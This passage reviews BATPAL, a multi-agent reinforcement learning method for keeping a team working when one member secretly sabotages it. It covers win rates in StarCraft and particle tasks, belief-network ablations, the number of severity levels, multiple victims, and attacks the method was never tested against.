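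The 14-point gap on 2s3z is too large to be due to chance over 250 battles. Chance differences in training are harder to rule out, because Kazari and Dán don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

BATPAL had mixed results on two further StarCraft maps. On 1c3s5z, it won at least 87% of the time under each of the seven attacks tested, while EIR-MAPPO never won more than 56%. On 11m, a map with eleven Marines, BATPAL's average win rate over the seven attacks was 61%, just above RAP's 59%. Under the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training, BATPAL won 29% of the time, compared with 51% for EIR-MAPPO.

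### Weak adversaries on both sides

The results support the criticism that training can settle on a weak adversary. In all four main tasks, EIR-MAPPO did worse at severity 4 than against the adversary from its own training, so that adversary was evidently well short of the worst case. In Spread, for example, EIR-MAPPO scored 0.67 against its own adversary and 0.49 at severity 4.

BATPAL has the same problem, because splitting the search into four ranges did not reliably find the most harmful adversary. On 2s3z, BATPAL's own four adversaries held it to between 0.55 and 0.70, but the one from EIR-MAPPO's training held it to 0.38. In the foraging task and in Spread, an adversary trained against a different team also did more damage than any of BATPAL's own. MMM was the only task where one of BATPAL's own adversaries did the most harm.

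A direct test would be to freeze the finished team and train a new adversary against it, as Li and colleagues did for every method they tested. Kazari and Dán don't report such a test. They evaluate all the methods against the same ten adversaries, so an attacker with time to study a BATPAL team might bring its win rate well below 0.38. Sun and Wang showed in their own setting that low regret against the attacks a team has met doesn't rule out a worse attack.

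### A true label that didn't help

To find out what the belief network contributes, Kazari and Dán trained one version of BATPAL without it and another that received the adversary's true type in its place. They compared the three versions on two tasks:

| Task and adversary | No belief | Learned belief | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, none | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2s3z, ACT | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
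| 2s3z, DYN-1 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2s3z, from Gen-Maxmin | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Spread, none | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Spread, ACT | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Spread, DYN-1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Spread, from Gen-Maxmin | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Under the ACT attack on 2s3z, the team won 72% of the time with the learned belief, 34% with the adversary's true type, and 33% with neither, so knowing the true type barely helped. The learned belief also did better than the true type in four of the other five attacks, all except DYN-1 in Spread.

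Kazari and Dán's explanation is that the type indicates how severe an attack is, but not what the attack consists of. An agent told "the second Stalker, level 4" responds as it learned to respond to the level-4 adversary in training. If ACT behaves differently, that response may be wrong. A learned belief depends on what the agent observes, so an unfamiliar adversary that sometimes resembles level 2 and sometimes level 4 can produce a belief in between. This presumably leads to a more suitable response.

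This is evidence that a team needs to do more than identify its traitor. The Known Type defender also knew what it was facing, but it won 75% of the time under ACT because it had practised against ACT. The version given the true type had not. In EIR-MAPPO's tests, teams given the true types did as well as teams that inferred them, but the attackers there had the same aim as the one in training. Knowing the attacker's type seems to help when the attack resembles something the team has practised against.

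*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a loose parallel, though it studies teams in changing environments, without traitors. One of its baselines is MAPPO with an added network that infers the current conditions. The paper concludes that recognising the conditions is not enough, because the policy also has to learn which changes its actions directly cause.

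BATPAL's ablation shares a weakness with EIR-MAPPO's, because only the belief network has a memory in the published settings. The version given the true type may therefore have no memory, since a label that never changes carries no information about earlier steps. Some of the fall from 72% to 34% could come from this lack of memory.

Other changes to BATPAL reduced its performance by a similar amount. Without clipped updates, the adversaries could easily leave their severity ranges, and the team's win rate under ACT on 2s3z was 41%. It was 42% when the team trained against four fixed adversaries, chosen to differ in how well they balanced harm and disguise. Under DYN-1, this team won only 14% of the time. The variety of BATPAL's adversaries therefore doesn't explain its results alone, and it seems to matter that they keep adapting to the team.

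### More levels and more victims

The number of levels made a large difference on 2s3z. Under ACT, BATPAL won 16% of the time with three levels, 72% with four and 79% with five. The jump from 16% to 72% is so large that chance differences between training runs may have contributed. With three levels, BATPAL did worse than EIR-MAPPO under all four attacks for which both results are available, and slightly worse in normal play. In Spread and on MMM, the number of levels hardly mattered. A designer can't tell in advance whether it will matter for their task.

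Adding levels makes training longer, though usually less than proportionally. With four levels, BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as plain MAPPO. It took only 10% to 19% longer than EIR-MAPPO, because each round updates at most one adversary.

BATPAL can also prepare for several victims at once by treating them as one large agent with a single severity. This is difficult because there are many possible combinations of victims, with 120 sets of three in a team of ten. Kazari and Dán trained a team for three victims on MMM. With two victims, the team won 32% of its battles under ACT, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. With three victims, no method won any battles under ACT, but BATPAL won 10% under DYN-1.

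### Aims that nobody tested

BATPAL is meant to protect a team from adversaries with unknown aims, but all ten test adversaries aim to harm the team. Some hold back or disguise themselves, but none pursues an unrelated goal, like the selfish agent in Figura and colleagues' model. None acts at random either, although Kazari and Dán cite hardware and software failures as a reason for the work. The tests show that BATPAL can handle different degrees of sabotage, but it is still unknown whether it can handle selfish or malfunctioning agents.

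Attackers can also target something other than the team's reward. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that robust training has mostly used attacks that minimise value. Their method, IBAL, repeatedly splits the team into two groups and trains it under attacks that stop the groups from influencing each other. One attack hides the parts of the first group's observations that depend most on the second group's actions. In a StarCraft team of eight, it blanked 35 numbers in one agent's observation, mostly those that showed its seven teammates. The other changes actions so that the groups no longer coordinate.

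Lee and colleagues report that IBAL is more robust than earlier methods under a range of attacks and copes much better when some agents are missing. A missing agent is quite similar to a Stalker that has run away. The attacks also differ in kind from BATPAL's because they remove the evidence a belief network depends on.

No other group seems to have published a test of BATPAL. Kazari and Dán built seven of the ten adversaries with their own methods, produced the other three by training the rival methods, and ran every comparison themselves. They also had to adapt two of the rival methods, because RAP was designed for a single agent and Gen-Maxmin for two. It is normal for a new method to have been tested only by its developers. Their code is public, so another group could freeze a BATPAL team and train its own attackers against it.
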